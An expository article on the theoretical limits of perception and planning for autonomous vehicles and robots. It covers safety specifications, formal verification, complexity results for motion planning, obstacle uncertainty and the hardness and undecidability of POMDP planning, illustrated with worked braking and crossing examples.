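# Theoretical limits of autonomous perception and planning, and what they mean for guaranteed safety

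## What would it mean to guarantee that an autonomous system is safe?

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, delivery drone or warehouse robot, that senses its surroundings and chooses its actions without a person directing each step. Engineers usually divide this work into perception, which estimates the surroundings from sensor data, and planning, which uses that estimate to choose future actions.

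Researchers in computer science, information theory, statistics and mechanics have shown that some problems in perception and planning probably have no method that is both general and fast, and that others have no general method at all. How much these theorems limit a real car or drone depends on the theorems' assumptions and on exactly what someone promises by calling the system safe.

### A car approaches a crossing

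Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian crossing. A van is parked beside the road, and a woman is waiting on the kerb. Perception software uses raw measurements from cameras, radar and laser scanners to detect the van and the woman, estimate their positions and speeds, and locate the car itself. The planner predicts where the woman might go over the next few seconds and selects a trajectory, such as slowing down early enough to stop if she steps out. A controller then turns the trajectory into steering and brake commands and corrects small deviations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) calls this loop the See-Think-Act cycle.

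The stages run independently, at different rates. In the textbook's example of a quadrotor drone, object detection runs about 30 times a second, the planner 10 times and the flight controller 200 times, while the three-dimensional map updates twice a second. At those rates, the car would travel about half a metre between runs of the object detector, 1.4 m between plans and 7 m between map updates, so the planner always works from slightly old information.

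Errors can enter anywhere along this chain. Perception may miss the woman, mistake her for a post or place her a metre from where she stands. The van may hide a child completely, so that the estimate is wrong even though the software has made no mistake. The planner may predict wrongly or run out of time before it finds a good trajectory. The road may be wetter than the controller's model of the brakes allows for. Errors also pass down the chain, so even a flawless planner can steer straight at a pedestrian if its estimate is wrong.

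Some newer systems replace the separate stages with one learned model that maps sensor data directly to actions. Gammelli and colleagues point out that such a system must still perform each function in some form. But it may have no internal point at which an engineer can measure the perception error and prove something about the rest of the system.

### The three parts of a guarantee

A safety guarantee is a proof that a system meets a stated safety property in a stated model of the world, or a proved bound on the probability that it does. It has three parts. The world model describes the environment, sensors and vehicle mathematically. The specification states precisely what counts as safe. The third part is the proof or bound itself, which holds if the world behaves as the model describes.

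This division comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verifier as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and outputs YES or NO. A NO usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the property, and some tools attach a checkable certificate to a YES. A recent research programme called guaranteed safe AI uses much the same scheme.

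A small guarantee for the car might use a world model that contains only people who stand still in the lane. Perception detects each of them from at least 40 m away and estimates their distance to within half a metre. The brakes take effect within 0.5 seconds and then slow the car by at least 6 metres per second every second. The specification is that the car stays at least 1 m from everyone. The policy, the rule that maps the system's observations to its next action, is to brake fully once the estimated distance falls to 25 m.

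The proof starts with the car's maximum stopping distance. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the car travels at most 6.9 m before the brakes take effect, then needs at most v²/2a = 13.9²/12, or about 16.1 m, to stop. The total is 23 m. An estimate of 25 m means a true distance of at least 24.5 m, so the car stops with about 1.5 m to spare.

On a wet road, where braking cuts speed by only 4 metres per second every second, the same car needs 31 m to stop and hits the person. The proof contains no error, but the road did not match its model.

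Richer models have problems too. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list all the variables that matter in rush-hour traffic. Engineers who verify computer chips often handle such unknowns by modeling an environment that can do more than the real one. On the road, they argue, this would produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless. For example, if the model lets pedestrians leap into the lane at any speed, no moving car can pass verification.

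Specifications are also difficult to write, because nobody has defined mathematically what it means to tell a human from other objects in an image. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for example the minimum distance it keeps from any object while moving. They also suggest deriving assumptions that the vehicle can monitor as it drives. A car that detected poor grip could then slow down before its guarantee stopped holding.

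### What "safe" can mean

People use "safe" for at least four different specifications, and a proof of one of them may say little about the others.

The strictest requirement is that the car never collides. It covers every behaviour that the world model allows, including bad driving by others, so even a stationary car can violate it when someone runs into it from behind. This is a reason to restrict the requirement to a car in motion, as Seshia and colleagues do in their example. But a car that has stopped on a railway line then satisfies the requirement even if a train hits it.

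A guarantee that a system "collides with probability below p" requires both a world model with probabilities and a unit of exposure, such as an hour or a kilometre. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day accumulate 365 million hours a year, so a bound of one collision per hundred million hours still permits an average of between three and four collisions a year. Because the bound is an average, it also permits a much higher risk on the few trips in thick fog.

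Whether a car "never causes a collision" depends on the rule for assigning blame, so a proof that it meets this specification relies on that rule as much as on the car's brakes. A car can meet the specification and still be in many crashes, as long as someone else is at fault under the rule each time.

"Safer than a human driver" is a relative standard, so a fleet could meet it and still kill pedestrians every year. Applying it requires choosing which drivers to compare against (all of them, or only sober and experienced ones), which roads to include, and which harms to count. It also requires measuring how safely those people drive, so a proof about the car's software cannot alone establish whether the car meets the standard.

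Within a single world model, a car that never collides also never causes a collision and meets any probability bound. The reverse implications do not hold.

### Finding a plan, checking it, and deciding every case

Proving that a plan is the best possible can be much harder than checking its length, as an example from Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* shows. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the data could check the length by adding up the legs. Proving that no shorter trip existed took another fourteen months and about 85 years of computing time spread across many machines.

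Similar gaps appear in driving. Finding a safe trajectory means searching a huge number of candidates, but checking one trajectory against one prediction of where other road users will be is quick, because a program only has to compare positions at each moment. Checking a policy is much harder, because the check has to cover every way they might act and every error the sensors might make.

A still more ambitious goal is a single algorithm that can correctly decide whether any given system is safe. Many of the best-known impossibility results are about algorithms of this kind. But a manufacturer only needs a proof about one car, and can design that car to make the proof easier.

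### The ladder of difficulty

In complexity theory, a problem is a set of instances, such as all possible road layouts with a start and a goal. Theorists study how an algorithm's running time on the worst instance grows with the instance's length, n. They consider an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time stays below a fixed power of n. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

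Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast translation of each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B then yields one for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. In the table below, each class down to NEXPTIME contains the classes above it.

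| Level | Intuition | What follows for its hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm finds the answer in polynomial time. | A fast algorithm exists. |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, as a short collision-free route might be. | No fast algorithm exists unless P = NP. |
| PSPACE | A polynomial amount of memory is enough, however long the computation runs; many questions about winning a game of limited length belong here. | No fast algorithm exists unless P = PSPACE. |
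| EXPTIME | An algorithm finds the answer in exponential time, 2 raised to a fixed power of n. | No fast algorithm exists. |
| NEXPTIME | Every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, though the proof itself may be exponentially long. | No fast algorithm exists. |
| Undecidable | No algorithm, however slow, answers correctly in every case. | No general algorithm exists at all. |

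Undecidability goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 on whether a program eventually halts. Suppose a program H could always determine this correctly. We could then write a program D that takes any program's text and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. If it does, D loops forever, and if it doesn't, D halts. Given its own text, D would halt exactly if it did not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

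If controllers can have unlimited memory, no algorithm can predict for every controller whether it will cause a collision. Given any program, we can build a controller that keeps the car parked while the program runs and drives it into a wall if the program finishes. Predicting whether the car will crash would then require predicting whether the program will finish, which is the halting problem, and no algorithm can solve that for every program. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

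Hardness also concerns a problem's worst instances, which may not resemble real streets. LaValle (2020) writes in *6.5 Complexity of Motion Planning* that lower bounds usually come from "bizarre, complicated examples" that the problem's definition allows but its author probably never had in mind. An NP-hard planning problem may be easy at every crossing in a given city. But hardness does undermine the promise of a planner or verifier that is fast and correct on every input.

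### Which results depend on unproved assumptions

The table's entries for NP and PSPACE are conditional because nobody has proved that P differs from either class. For this reason, LaValle (2020) warns in *Hardness and completeness* against calling a problem intractable just because it is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard. EXPTIME-hard and NEXPTIME-hard problems can be called intractable, since P provably differs from both classes. Undecidability results don't depend on an unproven assumption either.

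P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reviewed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. A week earlier, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now feels a proof "is not far", partly because Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved VP ≠ VNP. Theorists had regarded this algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP as a warm-up for the real problem since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

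In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a stronger assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three variables. It holds that every algorithm for this problem needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), up to a polynomial factor.

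Exponential lower bounds for planning or verification that were derived from the hypothesis have lost their support, although they may still be true, as Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). NP-hardness results never depended on the hypothesis. The algorithm also doesn't make it easier to verify a car. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

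Settling P versus NP might change little for engineers. Fortnow points out that even if P equals NP, the algorithm that proves it could be too slow to use. Software could also perform well on the instances people care about if P ≠ NP.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system, and complete if it certifies every safe one. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. If safety is undecidable for some class of systems, no verifier that always finishes can be both sound and complete for that class, because it would be an algorithm that decides safety.

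Designers who want guarantees generally keep soundness and accept that their verifiers will reject some safe systems. In the braking example, a cautious verifier might round the stopping distance up from 23 m to 24 m. It would then calculate a gap of only half a metre and reject the car, even though the car meets its specification in the model.

Simulation has the opposite weakness. A simulated crash is a counterexample within the model, but a search that finds no crash may not have tried the conditions that cause one. Seshia and colleagues count some such best-effort searches as "formal verification" if they start from a formal specification. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the word "verified" alone whether the method was sound.

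In a related sense, a planner is complete if it finds a plan or correctly reports that none exists. Many practical planners sample possible positions and are not complete in this sense. *Notions of completeness*, a section of LaValle's planning textbook, describes two weaker properties. A resolution-complete planner finds a plan in finite time if one exists, but may run forever if none does. A probabilistically complete planner finds an existing plan with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. If such a planner has found nothing after a tenth of a second, a safe trajectory may still exist.

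### Four kinds of limit

Much of the difficulty at the crossing is not computational. A limit is computational when the available data determine the answer but computing it takes too long, or when no algorithm can compute it in every case. Faster processors can help with the first problem, and engineers can often avoid both by restricting the kinds of system or road they need to handle.

A child hidden behind a van is an example of an informational limit. If the sensors return the same data whether or not the child is there, any given policy will respond the same way in both cases. Unlimited computing power would not change that, but a sensor on the far side of the road might.

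Statistical limits arise when conclusions rest on finite experience. A car that crashes on average once in a thousand independent crossings still has about a 37% chance of completing a thousand without a crash (0.999 to the power 1,000). A thousand crossings without a crash are therefore weak evidence that the true crash rate is below one in a thousand.

Physical limits remain even with perfect knowledge and instant computation. If the child runs out 10 m ahead of the car in the earlier example, the car cannot stop in time, because its brakes need 16 m. At 20 km/h the same car stops in about 5.4 m, including the half-second delay. Driving slowly past the van therefore makes up for the sensors' inability to detect what is behind it, but the journey takes longer.

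## How hard is it to plan a motion that avoids collisions?

Even if the car at the crossing knew exactly where the van, the woman and the hidden child were, it would still have to find a motion that gets it past them without a collision. How hard that is depends on how many moving parts the robot has, whether the obstacles move, and how precisely the robot knows where they are.

### Fixed obstacles in known positions

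Planners usually work in configuration space. A configuration is a list of numbers that fixes the position of every part of the robot, and the configuration space is the set of all such lists. The list contains two coordinates and a heading for a car on flat ground, and one angle per joint for an arm bolted to a table. Each number is a degree of freedom and adds a dimension to the space.

An arm with two joints has a configuration space like a flat map, with the shoulder angle on one axis and the elbow angle on the other. Each point on the map represents one position of the whole arm. A post on the table corresponds to the set of all points at which some part of the arm would touch the post. The sets for all the obstacles together form the obstacle region, and the rest of the map is free space. Planning a motion means finding a continuous curve through free space from the start to the goal,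 or reporting that none exists.

This reduces the robot to a point, but the space that point moves through can become enormous as joints are added. If a program divides the range of each joint into 100 steps, the map of a two-joint arm has 10,000 cells, and the map of a six-joint arm has a trillion.

In 1979 the computer scientist John Reif proved that planning is PSPACE-hard if the number of joints can grow without limit. The robots and obstacles in his proof are polyhedra, solids with flat faces, and ball joints connect the robot's parts. As LaValle (2020) explains in *Lower bounds for motion planning*, the proof uses a robot with many dangling parts that must work its way through a complicated system of tunnels. At any moment, the memory of a computer is a string of bits, and the positions of the robot's parts can represent that string. The tunnels let the robot advance only if it rearranges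 its parts in the way that the computer would rewrite its memory. The robot can therefore reach the far end exactly when the computation ends in "yes". (The computer has to be one that can undo each of its steps, because a robot can always back out of a tunnel.)

Much simpler problems are just as hard. In the warehouseman's problem, a planner must slide rectangular boxes from one arrangement to another in a rectangular room without turning them. Each extra box adds two dimensions to the configuration space. This problem is PSPACE-hard too, and so is the video game Sokoban, a version of it on a grid.

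*Some Algebraic and Geometric Computations in PSPACE* (Canny, 1988) matched Reif's lower bound with an algorithm that needs only a polynomial amount of memory, so path planning is PSPACE-complete. An older general method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, cuts configuration space into simple cells, and its running time is doubly exponential in the number of dimensions. Canny's roadmap algorithm instead builds a network of curves through free space. Its running time is singly exponential, which LaValle considers very close to the best possible. In six dimensions, the difference is roughly that between 2⁶ = 64 and 2^(2⁶) ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

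A car's configuration space has just three dimensions, but a car cannot slide sideways, so it cannot follow many of the curves through free space. Vega-Brown and Roy (2020) point out in *Task and Motion Planning Is PSPACE-Complete* that Canny's analysis does not cover such restrictions, and they knew of no upper bound on the complexity of complete planners for systems that have them.

Vega-Brown and Roy proved that planning for robots that also pick up and put down objects stays in PSPACE if, roughly speaking, every action gives the robot at least some fixed amount of room to choose where it ends up. Without a condition like this, the problem is undecidable. The fixed amount matters because, without it, a planner may not be able to tell in advance how long a plan it needs to try. For example, if each action can at most halve a robot's distance to a wall, the robot can get arbitrarily close,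 but no fixed number of actions is enough for every distance.

### Obstacles that move along known paths

At the crossing, some obstacles move. In *Motion Planning in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, first presented in 1985, Reif and Sharir assumed that the planner is given every obstacle's future path and that the obstacles do not react to the robot. They added time to the configuration space as an extra dimension. A motion is then a curve that always runs forwards in time, and a speed limit on the robot restricts how far the curve can tilt away from the time axis.

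If the obstacles are fixed and the robot has a fixed number of degrees of freedom, known algorithms can plan a collision-free motion in polynomial time. Reif and Sharir proved that when obstacles move in three dimensions, planning is PSPACE-hard even for a single disc with a speed limit, and NP-hard for a rigid cylinder with no speed limit. Neither problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time in general unless P = NP.

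The proof for the cylinder translates 3-SAT into a question of timing. Each variable in the logical formula gets a set of spinning half-discs. The discs for the first variable make half a turn in one second, those for the second in two seconds, those for the third in four, and so on. At every whole second, the positions of the discs give the time in binary, and we can read each digit as a value of true or false for one variable.

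The cylinder has to climb through a stack of levels, one for each clause of the formula. Each level has three narrow tunnels, one for each variable in the clause, and a half-disc blocks a tunnel unless its variable has the value that satisfies the clause. Other discs force the cylinder to make the whole climb almost instantly. It can get through at a given second only if the binary digits of the time satisfy every clause, so finding the right moment is the same as solving the formula. With 30 variables, the pattern repeats only after 2³⁰ seconds, or about 34 years.

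For the disc-shaped robot with a speed limit, Reif and Sharir used time as the memory of a computer. The robot keeps returning to a home position, and the time of each return, written in binary, encodes everything in the computer's memory at one step. Rotating gates read some of these bits and send the robot down the tunnel for the computer's current state. The tunnel leads to a ring in which spinning discs leave small moving pockets of free space. The robot has to stay in one pocket because it is too slow to cross to another, and it comes out after a set delay, chosen so that its next return time encodes the next step. The robot can be at home at the final moment only if the computation succeeds.

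These constructions don't look much like traffic. They need rotating obstacles, and in the proof for the disc some of them move at speeds that grow exponentially with the length of the problem's description. In metres per second, a 29-bit number is long enough to express a speed faster than light. Reif and Sharir left open whether the problem stays PSPACE-hard when speeds must be modest.

They also found much easier cases. In what they called asteroid avoidance, the robot and obstacles are convex and don't turn, each obstacle moves at a constant velocity, and the robot has a speed limit. If the robot can only move along a fixed line, an algorithm solves the problem in time proportional to n log n, where n is the number of obstacle edges. A car that keeps to its lane at a crossing and chooses only its speed faces nearly this problem, although the algorithm assumes that the robot can change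 speed instantly.

In the plane, their algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of obstacles k, but its bound grows as n to the power 2(k + 2). With five obstacles and n = 40 corners and edges in total, this expression equals 40¹⁴, which is more than 10²². An algorithm with a polynomial bound can therefore still be impractical, and this one also requires exact knowledge of where every obstacle will be.

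### Obstacles in uncertain positions

Real robots have to cope with errors in sensing, control and their model of the surroundings. Donald's *Error Detection and Recovery for Robot Motion Planning with Uncertainty* presents a framework for computing motions guaranteed to succeed despite all three. Such a plan has to work for every error within the assumed bounds, so the planner must track the set of places where the robot might be.

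Canny and Reif (1987) proved in *New Lower Bound Techniques for Robot Motion Planning Problems* that one form of this problem is NEXPTIME-hard for a robot with sensing and control errors among polyhedra in three dimensions. Unlike the results for known obstacles, this result rules out a fast general algorithm whether or not P equals NP.

Shimanuki and Axelrod's *Hardness of Motion Planning with Obstacle Uncertainty in 2 Dimensions* considers about the simplest robot possible, a single point moving in the plane. The robot has a probability distribution for the position of each obstacle's edges, based on its sensor readings. The obstacles don't move. The robot chooses a complete path in advance and follows it without learning anything new on the way. (A robot that updates its plan from new observations needs a richer model, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.) The task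 is to find the path with the lowest probability of a collision anywhere along it.

Shimanuki and Axelrod proved that planning a motion among uncertain obstacles is NP-hard, even when the planner is given a graph that already contains a solution. Many practical planners build such a graph, a fairly small network of configurations and the connections between them, and run a standard shortest-path search on it. The search is easy with known obstacles because the best way onwards from a junction does not depend on how the robot got there, but with uncertain obstacles it does.

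Suppose a delivery robot has to travel from a depot to a junction and then to a customer. On the first leg it can pass either a long hedge or a skip. On the second it can pass either the other end of the same hedge or a stack of crates. The hedge may stick out further than the sensors indicate, and if it does, it does so along its whole length and blocks the route past the hedge on both legs. The probability of a collision is 10% for the hedge, 8% for the skip and 5% for the crates, and the three are independent.

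| First leg | Second leg | Probability of a collision | Sum of the two risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Hedge | 10% | 20% |
| Hedge | Crates | 14.5% | 15% |
| Skip | Hedge | 17.2% | 18% |
| Skip | Crates | 12.6% | 13% |

A shortest-path search keeps only the safest way to the junction, the one past the skip, and then continues past the crates, for a total risk of 12.6%. Because it discards the way past the hedge at the junction, it misses the safest complete route, which passes the hedge twice. That route is safest because a robot that gets past one end of the hedge will also get past the other.

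To avoid this mistake, the search would have to record which obstacles the robot had already risked hitting on each route to the junction. Twenty obstacles have about a million possible subsets, and forty have about a trillion.

The hard instances in the proof use this effect to encode a logic problem. The path passes one loop for each variable, on the left for true or on the right for false. Later loops stand for clauses. Long, thin obstacles run from the variable loops to the clause loops, so the robot takes on no new risk at a clause that an earlier choice satisfies. Each unsatisfied clause adds a little risk, so finding the safest path also finds the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied at once.

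These layouts are contrived, with many overlapping obstacles. But Shimanuki and Axelrod also proved that in three dimensions the problem stays NP-hard when each obstacle overlaps with only a few others. *Hardness of 2D Motion Planning Under Obstacle Uncertainty*, a summary of the work, attributes the difficulty to long-term interactions between collision probabilities. It suggests that planners could accept a locally optimal path, or assume that distant parts of a route have little effect on each other.

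The theorem is about finding the safest path. Putting an upper bound on the risk of a given path is easier, which matters for safety guarantees. One method is to draw a "shadow" around each obstacle, a region that contains the whole obstacle with a probability of, say, 99%. A path that stays out of the shadow then has at most a 1% chance of hitting that obstacle. Adding these bounds over all the obstacles gives an upper bound on the total risk of collision.

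A delivery robot that added the risks of the two legs would go past the skip and the crates, and it could correctly guarantee a risk of at most 13%. Its method is sound, but it is incomplete because if the specification allowed only 11%, the robot would find no acceptable route even though one exists.

The theorem also does not rule out good approximations. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always come within a factor of about 1 + 1/n² of the lowest possible risk, where n measures the size of the problem. For large problems that factor is very close to 1, so a fast algorithm that always came within 10% of the lowest risk would not contradict the theorem.

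### Why planners work every day

*Survey on Advances in the Theory of Computational Robotics* (Reif, 1986) cites the hardness results as strong evidence that every planning algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of degrees of freedom. Yet factory robots with six or seven joints routinely plan their motions.

One reason is that six or seven is a fixed number. The PSPACE-hardness proofs for fixed obstacles rely on robots with ever more parts, while a manufacturer needs a planner for one particular arm. LaValle warns against making too much of this. If we restrict motion planning to robots with at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ degrees of freedom, which surely covers every robot anyone will ever build, the number of dimensions in the running time is at most a constant, and existing algorithms count as polynomial. This formal efficiency has no practical value. Even at ordinary dimensions, LaValle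 writes, cylindrical algebraic decomposition is not efficient in any practical sense.

The way we write a problem down can mislead us as well. Theorists measure running time against the length of the input, so padding each input with exponentially many useless bits would also put motion planning in P. An engineer therefore learns fairly little from whether a version of the problem is polynomial or PSPACE-hard without knowing what the hard instances look like and which quantities have to grow.

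Ordinary surroundings are often far from the worst case. The complexity of the free space for a robot with k degrees of freedom among n obstacles can grow as nᵏ. With three degrees of freedom and 100 obstacles, that is on the order of a million. Van der Stappen and Overmars studied settings with a low density of obstacles, where only a few sizeable obstacles are near any one spot. They say that such settings are common in practice and that the complexity of free space there grows only linearly with n. Their algorithm takes advantage of this by dividing up the two- or three-dimensional workspace before it works in configuration space.

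Planners for robots with many joints more often avoid computing the obstacle region. A probabilistic roadmap planner picks configurations at random, discards those in which the robot would collide, and connects nearby ones if the motion between them is also collision-free. It then searches the resulting graph for a path. A rapidly-exploring random tree grows branches from the start until one reaches the goal. Both methods only need a program that checks one configuration at a time for collisions.

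Sampling-based planners are probabilistically complete, but that guarantee assumes the path has some clearance on all sides, and it doesn't specify the number of samples needed. If the only way through requires each of six joints to be within a particular tenth of its range, a random configuration has a one-in-a-million chance of landing in the gap.

A sampling planner can be used safely even though it is incomplete. When it finds a path, a separate program can check that path thoroughly before the robot moves, and a safety proof can rely on the checker alone. If the planner finds no path in time, the robot needs a fallback, such as braking along a path it has already checked. This works only if the robot isn't yet in an inevitable collision state, from which every possible action leads to a collision.

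### Proving that no path exists

If a sampling planner has failed to find a way to reach a cup on a shelf after ten million attempts, there may be no collision-free path, or the planner may have missed one by chance. A robot that could distinguish between these cases could stop searching when no path exists and move another object out of the way first.

*Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs* (Li and Dantam, 2024) constructs proofs that no collision-free path exists. Each proof is a closed surface in configuration space that lies entirely inside the obstacle region and separates the start from the goal. On the flat map of a two-joint arm, the surface would be a loop drawn entirely within the blotches. Any continuous motion from start to goal has to cross this surface, so it must include a collision.

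Their program runs alongside a sampling planner and trains a classifier to separate the samples that the planner has connected to the goal (or to the start) from all the others. The classifier's boundary is a candidate surface. The program covers this surface with a fine mesh and checks the mesh points for collisions. If any points are in free space, the surface has a hole, and the program adds those points to the samples and trains the classifier again. Given enough time, either the planner finds a path or the program finds a surface with no holes.

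Li and Dantam ran the mesh and collision steps on a desktop computer's graphics processor. In two scenes with five-joint arms, the program took 8 and 22 seconds on average to prove that no path existed. With six joints, it took just under a minute in both scenes, though the time varied a lot between runs. They expected seven joints to be feasible on more powerful hardware but did not test this.

*Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning* (Rath, Jindal and Thomas, 2026) presents the newest method, which traces the boundary of the obstacle region directly instead of using a classifier. This also identifies which obstacles are in the way, which the robot could then try to move. In tests, the program took between 3 and 7 seconds for robots with four degrees of freedom and between 82 and 261 seconds for robots with five. With six, it ran out of memory on a graphics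 card with 8 gigabytes. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the space it lies in, so for a six-joint arm, a mesh with 100 steps in each direction would have ten billion points.

An infeasibility proof, which shows that no collision-free path exists, could itself serve as a safety guarantee. If a solid fence stands between a robot arm and a walkway, such a proof would show that the arm cannot reach people on the walkway without first hitting the fence, however badly its planner performs. An incorrect proof would be dangerous because it would certify an unsafe installation.

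Rath and colleagues' method can give wrong answers of this kind if its mesh is too coarse. In one test on an artificial map, a mesh three times coarser than usual closed a narrow gap, and the program wrongly reported that there was no path. They estimate how fine the mesh has to be for each robot but have not proved that the estimate is safe. For one of the five-joint robots, the estimate allowed a mesh size of at most 0.101, and they used 0.1. They also had no exact way to check the program's answers in their robot scenes, so they ran a sampling planner for 30 minutes and, if it found no path, assumed that none existed.

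## What changes when the robot cannot observe the full state?

Shimanuki and Axelrod proved that finding the safest path among uncertain obstacles is NP-hard, but in their model the robot gets no new information as it moves. A real car can slow down, look again and change its plan, so it also has to decide when more information is worth a delay. The standard model for such decisions is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Karl Johan Åström introduced in 1965.

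Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, define a POMDP by eight components:

- S, a finite set of states of the world
- A, a finite set of actions
- Z, a finite set of observations
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′
- O(s, z), the probability of observation z in state s
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s (a cost is a negative reward)
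- b, the initial belief, which gives the probability of each starting state
- H, the horizon, or number of steps

At each step the robot receives an observation and chooses an action, and the world moves to a new state. A policy can use everything the robot has observed and done so far. That history keeps growing, but the robot can condense it into a belief, a probability for each state, without losing anything that matters for the decision. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

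b′(s′) = O(s′, z) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / (the same expression added up over all s′)

The sum predicts where the world has moved, and the factor O(s′, z) then favours the states that make the observation likely.

### Passing a parked van

Suppose the car is approaching a van, and there is a 10% chance that a child behind it is about to run out. The car can pass at normal speed, crawl past, or wait a second and look for movement under the van. Each time it looks, it has a 70% chance of detecting movement if the child is there. Shadows and litter cause a false detection 10% of the time when nobody is there.

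The child does not move while the car is looking, so the belief changes only through the observation. After one clear look, the probability that a child is there is

0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.03 / 0.84 ≈ 3.6%.

If the look had detected movement, the same formula would give 0.07 / 0.16, or about 44%.

Suppose the penalty is 1,000 units for hitting the child, 20 for crawling past and 1 for each look. If there is a child, the car always hits them at normal speed and never hits them when crawling. In the last three plans below, the car crawls past as soon as a look detects movement.

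| Plan | Average cost | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pass at once | 100 | 10% |
| Crawl past at once | 20 | 0 |
| Pass after one clear look | 34.2 | 3% |
| Pass after two clear looks | 16.1 | 0.9% |
| Pass after three clear looks | 12.1 | 0.27% |

A single look does not help, because even if it is clear, passing would cost 36 on average and the car should still crawl. A planner that considered only one look would therefore never look, and would miss the plan that cuts the average cost from 20 to 12. This is why a POMDP planner has to plan several observations ahead.

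Even with the plan in the table that best balances collision risk against delay, the robot still hits a child at about one van in 370. A safety guarantee would limit the probability of a collision instead of trading it against delay. It would also depend on the assumption that each look is an independent chance to detect the child. If the van hides the child completely, looking does not help, and the probability stays at 10%.

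### Planning for a fixed number of steps

If the robot can always observe the true state, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), and planning is easy. The planner starts with the last step and finds the best action in each state. It then moves back one step at a time, using the values it has already computed. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, this takes about a billion simple operations.

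In a POMDP, the best action depends on the history. With three actions and two possible observations, a five-step policy must specify an action for each of 31 histories, so there are 3³¹ (about 600 trillion) such policies. Planning with beliefs avoids listing these policies, but there are infinitely many beliefs, and the function that gives the value of each one can have exponentially many pieces.

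*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that deciding whether some policy achieves a given expected reward within H steps is in P for MDPs but PSPACE-complete for POMDPs. This difficulty is therefore not just a shortcoming of known methods.

The hardness proof encodes a logic puzzle in which a player and a coin take turns setting the variables of a formula. The question is whether the player can make every clause true however the coin lands. In the corresponding POMDP, one clause is chosen at random at the start and hidden from the policy. The policy sets the player's variables, observes each coin toss, and receives a penalty if the hidden clause turns out false. It is guaranteed to avoid the penalty only if its choices satisfy every clause. If it could observe which clause was chosen, it would only have to satisfy that one, and the puzzle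 would be easy.

Bovy and colleagues proved that the problem stays PSPACE-hard even if the robot sees the true state with probability ½ at every step. It stays hard because the robot might never see the true state. Over 30 steps the chance of this is about one in a billion, but a policy that avoids every penalty must avoid them in that case too. The proof therefore has little bearing on a designer who is willing to ignore such small risks.

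Uncertainty about the world model can be just as hard to handle. Suppose a car observes its surroundings perfectly but does not know which of several models of the road is correct, and needs a policy that performs well under all of them. Bovy and colleagues report that this problem is PSPACE-complete too.

Settling for a nearly optimal policy does not, in general, make planning tractable. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) showed that for several kinds of POMDP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best one, unless complexity classes that most theorists think are different turn out to be equal.

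### Planning with no time limit

A customer might ask whether any policy gives a delivery robot a better than 99% chance of reaching the door without a collision, however long it takes. If the robot can observe the full state (an MDP), an algorithm can answer this in polynomial time. If it cannot (a POMDP), no algorithm can answer every question of this kind, as Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999).

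The proof builds on an older result about probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton has a fixed number of states, reads a word one letter at a time, and moves between its states at random, so it accepts each word with some probability. As Fijalkow (2017) explains in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*, the automaton is a POMDP in which the robot has no useful sensors. The letters are the robot's actions, a word is a complete plan, and the probability of acceptance is the plan's probability of success. An algorithm that could decide whether any plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold could therefore decide whether the automaton accepts any word with a probability above that threshold.

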